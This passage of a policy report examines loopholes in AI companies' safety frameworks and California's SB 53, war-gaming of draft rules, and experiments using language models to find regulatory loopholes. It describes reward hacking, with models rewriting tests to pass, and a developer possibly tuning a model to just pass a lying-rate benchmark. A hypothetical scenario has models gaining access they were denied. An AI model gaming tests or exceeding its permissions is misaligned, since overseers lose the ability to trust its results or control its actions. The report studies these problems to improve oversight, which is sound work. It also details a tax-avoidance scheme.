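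These statements document why Anthropic wanted to escape the promise, but they don't make this a grade 4 loophole. Anthropic withdrew the promise openly instead of claiming to keep it. Gallagher also doesn't identify a model that the old rule would have stopped.

### One framework for the public and another for the law

A company can also keep its strictest promises out of the document the law makes binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it sets out risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them.

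OpenAI did something similar in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework for the purposes of SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework describes practices that may go beyond the law. The new document repeats the definition of the Critical cyber level almost exactly and calls it "Tier 3". But its section on safety measures does not include the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development. It provides for "appropriate" measures and allows further development if the remaining risk is acceptable.

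This probably explains why Nolan could call the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July, even though it had been treated as legally binding in the February dispute. If the Attorney General can enforce only the governance framework, OpenAI could ignore the halt without violating its legal framework.

The governance framework states that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", so some of the older promises might still count. SB 53 also bans misleading statements regardless of which document they appear in, so a developer that publicly promised to halt but never intended to could still face a penalty. It would be much harder to penalise a developer that meant the promise and later changed its mind.

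OpenAI (2026) explained that the new framework puts the relevant parts of its approach into a document about specific legal obligations. Separate documents have a benefit, because companies might stop making ambitious promises if every one carried a penalty. But they also let a company advertise one standard while the state enforces a lower one. Both companies' conduct is at grade 3. A reviewer should compare the two documents threshold by threshold, and lawmakers could require the legal framework to include any safety commitment the company makes elsewhere about the same risk.

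### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts "rigorously", judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

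Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60%. OpenAI could argue that criminals will use the competitor's model anyway, so its stricter safeguards mainly inconvenience honest customers. Under the clause, it could then relax its safeguards until they stopped, say, 65%.

The argument has some force if the two models are interchangeable, but the competitor's model could be weaker at one crucial step or available to fewer people. OpenAI itself would judge whether they are interchangeable. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower the whole industry's standards to just above its own.

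OpenAI says it included the clause because a competitor's release limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the danger. It says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom". Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, which also let the company lower its safeguards in such a case if it acknowledged the risk. Both clauses are grade 2 because the companies have an obvious reason to use them but are not publicly known to have done so. Anthropic's 2026 revision suggests that a company can respond to competitors by rewriting its framework, without needing such a clause.

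### Labels that delay a safety report

In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House they would publish safety reports for significant new models. The word "significant" left them some discretion. Three later cases show how a company's description of a model can determine whether and when it publishes a report.

| Model | What happened | The company's reason | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | The first safety information appeared about three weeks after release | The release was "experimental" | 3 |
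| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | OpenAI released it without a system card | It was "not a frontier model" | 2 |
| Google's updated Deep Think mode, February 2026 | Google pointed to its evaluation of an earlier model | Deep Think was a mode of Gemini 3 Pro, not a new model | 3 |

The first label, "experimental", was the least convincing, because Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to all users of its app within days, and calling a release experimental doesn't reduce any danger that hasn't been tested for. OpenAI's argument was stronger, since it already had more capable models than GPT-4.1. Still, readers couldn't check whether GPT-4.1 was safe enough to release without a report unless OpenAI published the evidence that a report would contain.

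The Deep Think case is harder. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that difference came from letting the model think for longer, since an earlier version of Deep Think had already scored about 45%, but the new score was still nearly double that. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

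In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", so the name of the underlying model shouldn't have mattered. Google later told the Midas Project that it had run additional safety evaluations before the launch. If so, it may have kept its promise to test but published only the older results.

SB 53 has closed part of this gap by requiring transparency reports for every newly deployed frontier model and every substantially modified version of an existing one. Calling a model experimental doesn't remove that duty, and a compute threshold determines whether it is a frontier model. The remaining weakness is that the developer still makes the first judgement about whether a model has been "substantially modified". It would help to require a new report whenever a model's score rises by a stated amount on any of several tests named in advance, whatever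 the company calls the update.

### A threshold tied to one benchmark

A number can make a promise clearer, but it also gives the developer an exact target. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework under which it couldn't release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. The test puts a model under pressure to make a false statement, then compares its answer with what it says without that pressure.

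About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that the release violated the policy, according to the company's own documents. Gallagher writes that xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding, and answers that dishonesty may matter more in a coding agent, which can act on a computer as well as talk. If the framework had no exception for coding models, xAI broke a voluntary promise rather than using a loophole. SB 53 wasn't yet in force.

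The later Grok 4.1 Thinking is a better example of a possible loophole. It scored 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but comparing it with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) On a test with 1,000 questions, a model with a true lying rate of 51% would have about an 11% chance of scoring 49% or less. A developer could also train a model on similar questions until it passed, without making it more honest elsewhere.

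We can't tell from one score near the threshold which of these happened, or whether xAI simply improved the model, so the score is weak grade 3 evidence. A better threshold would use several tests, including some the developer hasn't seen, and require a margin larger than the likely error. It would also state which models it covers. xAI (2025) declared in its December framework that the text complied with SB 53, so exceptions the company invents later could now have legal consequences.

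### When a framework should change

Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They wrote the first versions before anyone had much experience with the dangers, and some of the categories turned out to be impractical. For instance, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list because much of the relevant information is classified and a company can't study the subject properly alone. xAI (2026) reserves the right to change its approach and expects "significant changes" as its models improve.

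Revisions can also make a framework stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presented this as part of a general tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the intrusion. A law that froze frameworks would make such improvements harder.

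Karnofsky's argument is harder to dismiss. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop while its rivals continue, the people who run the tests will face pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it. They might measure more honestly under a softer rule. Gallagher notes that the policy analyst Dean Ball has also defended SB 53's lack of prescribed standards as a strength while the technology changes so quickly.

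However, the same pressure can lead a company to weaken a promise just when it starts to matter. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Pressure on the testers is at least as good a reason to have someone else, such as an independent auditor, do the measuring as it is to remove the consequence.

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year, but the developer can weaken the text without permission, and the law sets no standard for the justification it must publish. The developer has 30 days after a change to publish the new text and its reasons, so it might adopt a weaker version on 1 March, release a model under it on 2 March and publish both documents on 31 March. This is a possible reading, at grade 1, but the Attorney General could reply that an unpublished framework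 isn't valid.

A developer can also call a change a clarification. OpenAI announced its reading of the misalignment rule in a note near the end of a system card. SB 53 required a separate justification if the note narrowed the rule, but not if it only explained what the framework had always meant. Lawmakers could remove the incentive to call changes clarifications by requiring developers to publish every change and interpretation before relying on it, and by applying the old text to any model already in testing. An exception for urgent changes that make a framework stricter would let companies respond quickly to new dangers.

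There is also evidence that companies sometimes accept expensive limits. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until they could meet its new security requirements, and that it would keep its largest training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. It wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

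The slowdown is evidence that companies won't always reinterpret a rule to keep a product on schedule. OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep training, and few outsiders could have contradicted it if it had declared its existing safeguards adequate. But it acted after a very public accident, and the framework's promise to halt didn't clearly require the pause, because OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level. Different executives might have continued training under the same framework.

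## Running a war-game of a draft rule

One careful reader can carry out all the tests described so far, but some strategies appear only when several people react to one another. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) faced this problem when planning its 1994 auctions of radio licences, which would sell many licences at once over many rounds of bidding. Each bidder would do best by waiting to see what the others would pay, and if everyone waited, nobody would bid. According to *The Greatest Auction in History* (McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie), the economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson solved this with an "activity rule". In every round, a bidder must hold the highest bid or make a new one on a set share of the licences it hopes to win. If the share is 50%, a bidder that wants 12 licences has to compete for at least six from the start.

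Milgrom and Wilson were experts in auction theory. No comparable theory exists for AI laws, but drafters can look for such problems with a *war-game*, in which people with opposed interests play the firms, officials and others whom a rule would affect. A desk reviewer only asks what a firm could do with a clause, but in a war-game a player does it, the regulator's player responds, and the firm's player gets another turn. A war-game takes many more people, so it makes sense to finish the desk review first and correct the mistakes one lawyer can find alone.

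### Designing the exercise

The organisers first choose the roles, which should include people who want different things. *Windmill 2007* (Harvey, Liddell and McMahon, 2007) describes a two-day simulation of England's health service with nearly 70 participants. Managers, doctors, regulators and people from private companies played roles that matched their real jobs, so they didn't have to guess how someone in another job would think. This is harder to copy for an AI law, because a developer's lawyer who knows a good loophole has a reason to keep it secret. Former employees, or lawyers who no longer advise such firms, may be more willing to share what they know.

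Each player then needs private information, since real firms know things that regulators don't. A fictional setting helps too. Windmill 2007 was set in the invented county of "Glicestershire" and used data from real organisations under changed names, so that players wouldn't feel bound by what they knew of a real place. In an AI exercise, an invented company also lets players behave badly without implicating their employers.

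Players also need a reason to try hard. Cybernomics' *Plans and Procedures for the Experimental Testing of the FCC Package Bidding*, a test plan for a later set of auction rules, used cash payments. The organisers told each of 30 players what every licence was worth to them, and paid them the difference between that value and the price they paid. A player who valued a licence at 42 million experimental dollars and won it for 40 million would keep 2 million, which Cybernomics exchanged for 20 real dollars. Players could also earn a bounty by finding errors in the bidding software. An AI exercise could, for example, award points for releasing a model on time and a cash prize for the most profitable lawful strategy.

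The war-game should have at least two rounds, each covering months or years of simulated time, so that players can respond to what others did. The text of the rule stays fixed within a round. Windmill 2007 simulated 2008/9 and then 2010/11, and its designers adjusted the rules and the issues in play between the two rounds.

A referee decides whether each move is lawful but should never suggest one. When the rule's wording is unclear, the referee can estimate the chance that a court would accept the player's reading and then settle the question with a random draw at those odds, because real firms also have to act without knowing what a court will decide.

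A separate note-taker should record each strategy, the exact clause it used, the referee's ruling and what the player gained. If the note-taker writes only that "the developer avoided reporting", the drafters won't know which words to change. Cybernomics planned to report any inconsistencies and potential loopholes after each day of bidding.

Finally, the drafters repair the text and the players try again. Cybernomics ran its second test, with newly trained players, because the FCC had changed the rules. It also gave some bidders limited budgets and deliberately worsened a known problem: when one company bids for a whole package of licences, smaller bidders may have to outbid it together, and each may hold back in the hope that the others will pay more.

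### The Rubber Windmill

In 1989 the British government announced an "internal market" for the National Health Service. Local health authorities and some family doctors would buy care, and hospitals would compete to provide it. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, refused to hold a formal pilot because he expected it would take years to negotiate, run and assess. That year, the health authority for East Anglia commissioned a simulation called the Rubber Windmill, which ran in spring 1990, a year before the market was due to start.

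*The NHS Internal Market* (MacKillop, Sheard and colleagues, 2018) transcribes a 2017 seminar at which Greg Parston, the exercise's principal designer, described how it worked. Over three days, managers and officials played their own jobs while outside experts, including a former head of New York City's public hospitals, adjusted the conditions. Parston said the organisers "pushed it until it broke" to find out what would break it.

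The market collapsed towards the end. *Opposition to the government's NHS reforms*, a history of the period, attributes this to conflicting financial and competitive pressures. Parston's explanation was that when local councils lost money, they could no longer look after patients who were ready to leave hospital, so beds stayed full and the hospitals couldn't fulfil their contracts. Someone who read only the plans for the hospital market might well have missed this, because the cause lay in the councils' budgets. The players also discovered that nobody had worked out how the purchasers of care should do their job.

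The people at the seminar disagreed about whether the exercise had changed anything. Ken Jarrold, a senior manager at the time, said it had a "huge impact" on the service. Parston believed it had strengthened the case for introducing the market in stages and had led many regions to set clearer health goals. Clarke said he had never heard of it, but that he might have forgotten. They were speaking 27 years later, and Parston had an obvious interest in the answer. Even on his account, the exercise affected how officials carried out the reform, not the text of the law. The market opened on schedule in April 1991.

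East Anglia repeated the exercise every year. *Changes 'could force patients to go private'* (Timmins, 1994) reported that members of the public took part for the first time in 1994. In the exercise, they found they couldn't influence decisions, and those who could afford it turned to private care. Patients also lost trust in family doctors who controlled budgets. A later government abolished those budgets, so nobody can tell whether this would have happened in practice.

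### Auction rules in the laboratory

The FCC held its first licence auction in July 1994, less than a year after the August 1993 law that allowed it to auction licences. In *The Results of Some Tests of Mechanism Designs*, Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1997) analysed more than 130 test auctions that researchers ran at the California Institute of Technology for the FCC and others during the debate over the design. In *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, Plott (1997) explains that researchers used experiments first to test broad rules, then to help develop the software, and finally to guide the management of the first real auctions.

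These tests had a measure of success that the Rubber Windmill lacked. When experimenters decide in advance what each licence is worth to each player, they can calculate whether the licences went to the players who valued them most, and compare one set of rules with another. An AI reporting law has no such measure, so its drafters would have to argue about what counts as a good outcome.

The auctions were a success, and governments around the world copied the design. But bidders still found ways to game it, for example by bidding on a rival's favourite licence to punish the rival for competing elsewhere. Giberson's *FCC Auction Design* quotes the economists David Porter and Vernon Smith, who wrote that such behaviour may have surprised the FCC but "had been observed many times in laboratory experiments". Porter and Smith are experimenters themselves and wanted the FCC to do more testing, but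 if they are right, the FCC's main problem was that it didn't use the evidence that already existed.

In its first auction, the FCC offered small businesses and firms owned by women or minorities a 25% discount, and none of them won a licence. In the second, it raised the discount to 40%, and such firms won every licence that carried the discount. McAfee and colleagues think people set up some of these firms to claim it. A laboratory experiment with a fixed list of bidders can't reveal this strategy, because players can't set up new companies. In an AI exercise, players should therefore be free to create subsidiaries, move staff and sell models to each other.

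### Gaming California's carbon market

California requires large polluters to hold an allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, and lets them trade these allowances. UCLA's Emmett Center did a desk review of the proposed rules in August 2011 and found manipulation unlikely, according to its *Rules of the Game Recap*. The centre kept that view after the state adopted the rules.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which regulates the market, also commissioned a group of economists to look for weaknesses. The group held a public meeting in June 2012 and asked companies and others which rules they thought were open to disruption (CARB, *Market Simulation Group*). It then used a computer model instead of human players. The final *Report of the Market Simulation Group on Competitive Supply/Demand Balance* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2014) appeared more than a year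 after the market opened, so drafters could use it only to amend rules already in force.

Borenstein and colleagues found that a large firm could profit by creating a shortage of emissions allowances. Companies had until late 2015 to hand over allowances for their 2013 and 2014 emissions, but they couldn't use allowances dated 2015. A large firm could buy far more of the older allowances than it needed and lock many of them away for use in later years. Other companies would then run short, and the firm could sell them the rest of its surplus at a high price.

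In the model, the price had a 2% chance of rising high enough to trigger the state's emergency reserve of allowances. If a firm removed 10% of the roughly 330 million allowances, the chance rose to at least about 7%. Under more pessimistic assumptions about how much companies could cut their emissions, removing the same share raised the chance from 4% to at least about 13%.

One proposed fix was to let companies exchange 1.25 allowances dated 2015 for one dated 2014. If 2015 allowances cost $12, nobody would pay more than 1.25 × $12 = $15 for a 2014 allowance, so hoarding would be much less profitable.

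The desk review and the simulation are consistent, because Borenstein and colleagues also considered manipulation less likely than an ordinary market. But the simulation gave the regulator a strategy, a rough estimate of the danger and a fix. The Environmental Defense Fund's *California Carbon Market Watch* reported no signs of manipulation in the first year. That is reassuring but doesn't disprove the estimate, since an event with a 7% chance usually doesn't happen.

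California already limited how many allowances one firm could hold, which makes hoarding harder. But in experiments with human traders, *Emission Market Design* found that tight limits led traders to save fewer allowances for later, so they had less to sell when prices rose, and prices varied more. Drafters who close one loophole should run the war-game again to see what else the fix changed.

### Red-teaming SB 1047

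Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, took a similar approach in *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024). He asked how officials could misuse SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. He gave each official a motive, then searched the bill for clauses that would serve it.

His first scenario is set in 2030. A security company releases a faulty update that stops millions of computers from starting and causes $400 million in damage. A small subcontractor had checked the code with a tool built on another developer's AI model. A prosecutor who wants publicity goes after that developer because it is rich and well known.

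SB 1047 set its threshold for harm at $500 million, but another clause covered "other grave harms" of "comparable severity". In a war-game, the player acting as prosecutor argues that an accident causing $400 million in harm is comparable, and that the accident itself proves the developer didn't take reasonable care. The developer may settle even if it expects to win, because a long lawsuit would cost more than settling.

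In the second scenario, an official wants to stop AI development altogether. The bill required developers to send the state their safety plans. The official could open an investigation into each plan, demand more information and perhaps ask a court to halt development in the meantime. The official could also issue guidance stating that no developer who takes reasonable care would release an open model.

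Chilson's reading of "comparable severity" is possible, though a court might object that it makes the $500 million figure pointless. Drafters could remove the doubt by deleting the clause. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no such catch-all. The rest of the first scenario is weaker, because the model only failed to detect somebody else's mistake. Chilson accepts that the final draft gave developers a better defence than earlier ones. He opposed the bill and distrusted its supporters, which probably helped him find ways to abuse it but makes him a poor judge of how likely those abuses were.

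Chilson also played every part himself. In a group exercise, someone playing the developer could produce records of its safety tests and refuse to settle, and the prosecutor would have to decide whether the case was still worth bringing. He listed other scenarios that would suit a group, such as a company using the law to slow down a competitor, or an auditor trying to keep a client happy. He announced a programme to red-team AI legislation and invited others to join.

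Yew and Demirchyan, in *Red Teaming the Law*, propose treating the review of a regulation as a zero-sum game with several players, in which one side's gain is always another's loss. This is early-stage work on a method, not a report of a war-game with human players. The zero-sum assumption leaves out important cases in which both sides gain or lose together. A developer and a regulator both lose if a dangerous model escapes, and both may prefer a vague rule that lets them avoid an argument.

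No full war-game of a frontier AI law has become well known, as the Rubber Windmill did for the health service. One may have taken place in private, since companies and legislators have little reason to publish theirs. Exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an AI emergency aren't a substitute, because they test how well people react rather than what the wording of a law allows.

### A sample exercise for a reporting law

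Suppose a legislature is considering this draft:

"A frontier developer must report within 72 hours any event in which a model gains access that the developer had denied it. The state may not use a prompt, honest report as evidence against the developer that filed it."

Both sentences resemble repairs to SB 53 discussed earlier. The exercise has five roles with two people each, plus a referee and a recorder.

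| Role | Private information | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Its models have caused 59 trivial incidents and one serious one, an intrusion into another company | Releasing its next model on time and avoiding lawsuits |
| Small developer | It can't afford a monitoring team | Selling its first product before its money runs out |
| State reporting office | Its staff can read ten reports a week | Warning companies that are in danger |
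| Attorney General | An election follows the last round | Winning or settling cases, especially against famous companies |
| Hosting company | Somebody has broken into its systems | Finding out who did it and limiting the damage |

**Round one** covers six months. The large developer might report the serious incident at once and the trivial ones later, and the office would warn the hosting company. The Attorney General can't use the report as evidence, but now knows which computer logs to demand, and sues using those.

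**Round two** covers the next six months, with a similar set of incidents. The large developer has learned that a clear report leads to a lawsuit, so it reports all 60 incidents on the same day, in the same dry wording. Every report is prompt and honest, but the office needs six weeks to read them, and the hosting company may get its warning too late.

The small developer has also watched the lawsuit. It gives its models permission to use all its systems, so it has never "denied" them access to any. It now has fewer incidents to report, but its models have become more dangerous.

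A good desk review would probably catch the small developer's strategy. The flood of reports is harder to foresee because it makes sense only after the Attorney General has sued and works only if the office is understaffed.

Before **round three**, the drafters make two repairs. Developers must file serious incidents separately and list trivial ones once a month. The draft also names actions that developers must report whatever permissions the model had, such as entering another company's systems or switching off monitoring. The players then replay the events of round two, with the two developer teams swapped so that neither simply repeats its old moves. The record might look like this:

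| Strategy | Words it relied on | Referee's ruling | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a serious report among trivial ones | "any event" | Lawful | Works only if the developer can call the serious incident trivial |
| Allow the models everything | "had denied it" | Probably lawful | Fails for the actions on the list |
| Use a report to decide which logs to demand | "may not use a ... report as evidence" | Lawful | Still works |

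The first row shows that the draft still needs a definition of "serious". The third may not be a loophole, since legislators may want the Attorney General to investigate serious accidents. If they do, they should know that these investigations gave the large developer its reason to flood the office.

### How exercises fail

Players are often too polite. Colleagues who will meet again next week may not want to look ruthless, and a company's employee may not want to reveal what the company would do. This has likely happened if the record contains only strategies the desk review had already found, or if the player acting as Attorney General never sues anyone. Such a game does not prove that the draft is sound. To encourage tougher play, organisers can ask for anonymous written moves, or have two teams play the same developer and compete for the prize.

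With too few players, some interests have nobody to act for them. No members of the public took part in the first four years of the Rubber Windmill, so it couldn't show how patients would react. Harvey and colleagues admit that their exercise had too few doctors, politicians and patients compared with real life. Organisers can spot this problem when players keep asking them what an absent party would do.

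A referee can also bias the result, usually without meaning to. If the referee expects a clause to fail, every doubtful ruling may go against it. A second referee can check for this by ruling on the recorded moves without seeing the first referee's decisions. If the two often disagree, the result depends more on the referee than on the text. Organisers can bias the result in the same way through the events they introduce. In the Rubber Windmill, the simulated market collapsed while outside experts were adjusting the conditions to find its breaking point, so the collapse was good evidence of a weak point but poor evidence that the real market would fail.

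The most tempting mistake is to treat a war-game's result as a forecast. Harvey and colleagues warned against this, partly because central government interfered very little in their simulation. In July 2010, during the period their second round covered, a new government announced it would abolish the local purchasing bodies at the centre of the game.

A percentage in the final report can mislead, because a single game is only one observation. If two of three developers in a game avoided reporting, this doesn't mean that two thirds of real developers would. By contrast, researchers could compare auction rules because they had run more than 130 auctions. A strategy that succeeds in a game reaches at most grade 2 on the five-step evidence scale, because a game can't show that any real firm has used it.

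## Using language models to search for loopholes

A war-game takes many people several days and produces a single observation. A language model can read the same draft hundreds of times and propose a new plan each time, for little more than the cost of computing. Researchers have tried this on tax law, securities rules, invented institutions and statutes that lawyers had deliberately damaged. They do not appear to have published a trial on an actual AI law, so a drafting office has to judge the method by its results in these other areas.

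### The SocioHack experiment

A model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model rewarded when a program passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argued that regulations resemble rewards, because they set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but only partly state their purpose. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems, to test whether a model trained to do well under the rules would find loopholes in them.

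Thirty-two of the systems are real rules that people exploited and regulators later amended, such as the US rule that lets company insiders sell shares under a plan made in advance. The amendments were removed from the rules and used as an answer key. Another 20 systems are synthetic, with planted loopholes. The last 20 are the synthetic systems rewritten for invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that nothing in the wording resembles a real institution.

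Each round of training works like this:

1. The model reads the rules and the scoring system, and writes six plans for getting a high score. Nobody asks it for a loophole.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions, works out the consequences from a description that the first model can't see, and calculates the score.
3. A plan that breaks the rules earns nothing. The others earn more the higher they score, with a bonus for beating the best plan so far.
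4. Gemini writes a patch against each successful exploit and adds it to the rules.
5. Training adjusts the first model towards the plans that earned most, and the next round begins.

Ten rounds produce 60 plans per system. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba, and compared the results with those of three methods that used the same number of plans but no training. Plain repeated sampling produces all 60 plans without feedback, repeated prompting shows the model the growing list of patches, and evolutionary search combines and alters the best plans.

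The table shows *recall*, the share of the loopholes in the answer key that each method found.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by reward | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Plain repeated sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

On the historical rules, training also had the highest *precision* (the share of a method's strategies that matched a real amendment), at 90.85% compared with 84.34% for plain sampling.

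Training's lead in recall on the historical systems may amount to only 24 loopholes. The percentages fit ten amendments per system, which would mean that training found 196 of 320 loopholes and plain sampling found 172. Training didn't lead on the other two sets. Evolutionary search did slightly better than training on the synthetic rules, and plain sampling did better than training by more than eight points on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a system with one planted loophole leaves little to find after the first success, whereas real rules have several weak points. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

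The plain-sampling result may matter more to a drafting office, because the office can use the same method without training a model. A model of modest size, without further training, found over half of the historical loopholes in 60 attempts.

### What the model found

In the airline system, a traveller scores one point for every dollar saved and fifty for arriving. The trained model's plan was *hidden-city ticketing*. If a flight from A to C with a stop at B costs less than a flight from A to B, the traveller buys the ticket to C and gets off at B. Under the plan, the traveller takes only hand luggage, because a checked bag would continue to C, and leaves out the frequent-flyer number, because including it would make the pattern easier to spot.

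This one plan counted as a match for nine of the ten real amendments, which seems generous. For instance, it recommended comparing fuel surcharges. Liu and colleagues treat this as exploiting a gap in how airlines audit the surcharges, but any careful traveller compares prices. Leaving out the frequent-flyer number looks more like hiding a breach of the airline's terms than complying with them.

Under US law, a brand-name drug company that sues a generic competitor over a patent can delay approval of the generic by 30 months. Companies used to obtain several delays in a row, until Congress limited them to one in 2003. The first patch in the drug-patent simulation closed the same loophole. The next patches restricted payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches covered tactics that Congress had only proposed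 to restrict as of 2026, such as moving patients to a slightly altered drug before the old patent expires.

Liu and colleagues say the search repeated the real history and then went beyond it. But the proposals had also been public, so the model may have read about them in training.

### Memory, judges and simulated profits

The model may have remembered loopholes in the historical set instead of finding them, because news reports, forums and policy documents had described every one. Results on the fictional set ease this concern somewhat. The model trained by reward found 52% of the planted loopholes there, about as many as in the synthetic versions with realistic language, so it didn't depend on recognising an institution. But those loopholes were of well-known types, and human annotators had made sure that a search could discover them. A better test would use amendments that regulators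 adopted after the model's training data ended.

The precision figure depends on a model's judgement, since Gemini decided which strategies matched which amendments. Two people labelled 100 of these pairs independently and agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini agreed with the final human answer on 93. Of the 50 pairs it had called matches, 47 were correct, and 4 of the 50 it had rejected were matches after all. Applying those error rates to the reported precision gives roughly

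0.9085 × 0.94 + 0.0915 × 0.08 ≈ 0.86.

So about 86% is a fairer estimate, though the sample is small. In some of the false matches, the strategy did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes.

The profits are simulated as well. Human reviewers accepted about 90% of Gemini's readings of the plans, but no court ruled on the plans and no competitor or regulator responded to them. "Compliant" means only that a model found no violation of the listed rules. On the five-step evidence scale, a strategy from such a search is grade 1 (a possible reading), or grade 2 if someone would clearly profit from it.

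The model also can't reliably judge the loopholes it finds. When Liu and colleagues asked it whether its own loopholes were exploitative, it flagged only 37% on average. It did better when a strategy used obvious legal or ethical language, and worse when the strategy depended on an ambiguous procedure or on how two institutions interacted, which is where a drafter most needs help.

### Why patches to the wording fail

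In five of the historical systems, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The airline system ended with 65 distinct loopholes and 54 patches, and the drug-patent system with 64 loopholes and 58 patches. Many of the later plans scored poorly but kept the original mechanism, reworded to fit the patches.

California's SB 53 illustrates the problem. As described earlier, a developer could avoid the duty to review risks before "extensive" internal use by calling heavy use a pilot project. Suppose the legislature responds by defining extensive use as use by more than 100 employees. The developer could then give access to 99 employees, each running a thousand AI agents. The new definition prevents the relabeling, but the duty still depends on something the developer can change without making the model safer. Basing the duty on what the model may do without human approval, as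 proposed earlier, would address that flaw.

Patching could still work despite the results of the long runs. Gemini wrote the patches, and a good legislative drafter might write better ones. In three of the five systems, the highest-scoring plan appeared within the first 13 rounds, so later loopholes were usually less profitable. In four of the five systems, no plan got past the rules in the final round. Either the patches had started to work or they had come to forbid almost everything, and it's hard to tell which with only six plans per round.

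Liu and colleagues also tried multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found most of them. Larger penalties deter open violations, but a plan that complies with the wording of the rules incurs no penalty.

### Damaged statutes and tax shelters

Other researchers have set language models harder tasks, and the models scored much lower. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) studies undiscovered legal flaws that can disrupt a government as soon as someone notices them. In 2017, for example, Australians realised that several members of parliament held a second citizenship, which the constitution had prohibited for members since 1901. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

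To test whether models could find such flaws, Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers create puzzles by making small, plausible changes that broke something important in real legislation. In one puzzle, slight changes to the definitions legalized a range of conduct that everyone would expect the statute to prohibit. Each puzzle took 3 to 10 hours to write. The models received the original and altered texts and had to find the planted flaw and explain why it mattered.

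The best of six models, a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 2.2%. The percentages are consistent with a set of only nine puzzles, which would explain the wide margins. With margins this wide, the ranking means little. Sadler and Sherburn expected lawyers to do much better but didn't report testing any.

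Models found 61% of loopholes in SocioHack and 10% in the puzzles, but these figures measure different things. SocioHack counted a loophole as found if any of many plans matched it, while the puzzle figure is the average success rate of single attempts. The gap therefore doesn't show that one group used a better model. If every attempt at a puzzle had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 60 attempts would almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.9^60 ≈ 99.8%). But attempts by the same model aren't independent. An average of 10% could also mean that the model nearly always solves one puzzle and never solves the others, in which case more attempts wouldn't help.

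Tax law provides a test with real avoidance schemes. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, reconstructed 36 American strategies, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. They then gave models three kinds of task:

- *Fill in a missing step.* The best of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got slightly over half of the steps fully right.
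- *Invent a whole strategy* from the facts, the goals and the relevant law. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working strategy in 11 of 36 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.
- *Recognise a strategy that can't work.* After the researchers had replaced a crucial step, Claude Sonnet 4 still called 20 of the 36 strategies viable, Gemini 14 and o3 12.

One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new, since Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier version of it. The strategy uses an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose one bet gains $100, the other loses $100, and the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund. The fund closes the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss for tax purposes. Other investors then put in money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10%, and the fund closes the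 winning bet. The taxpayer reports a $10 gain and therefore a net loss of $80, although the fund lost nothing overall.

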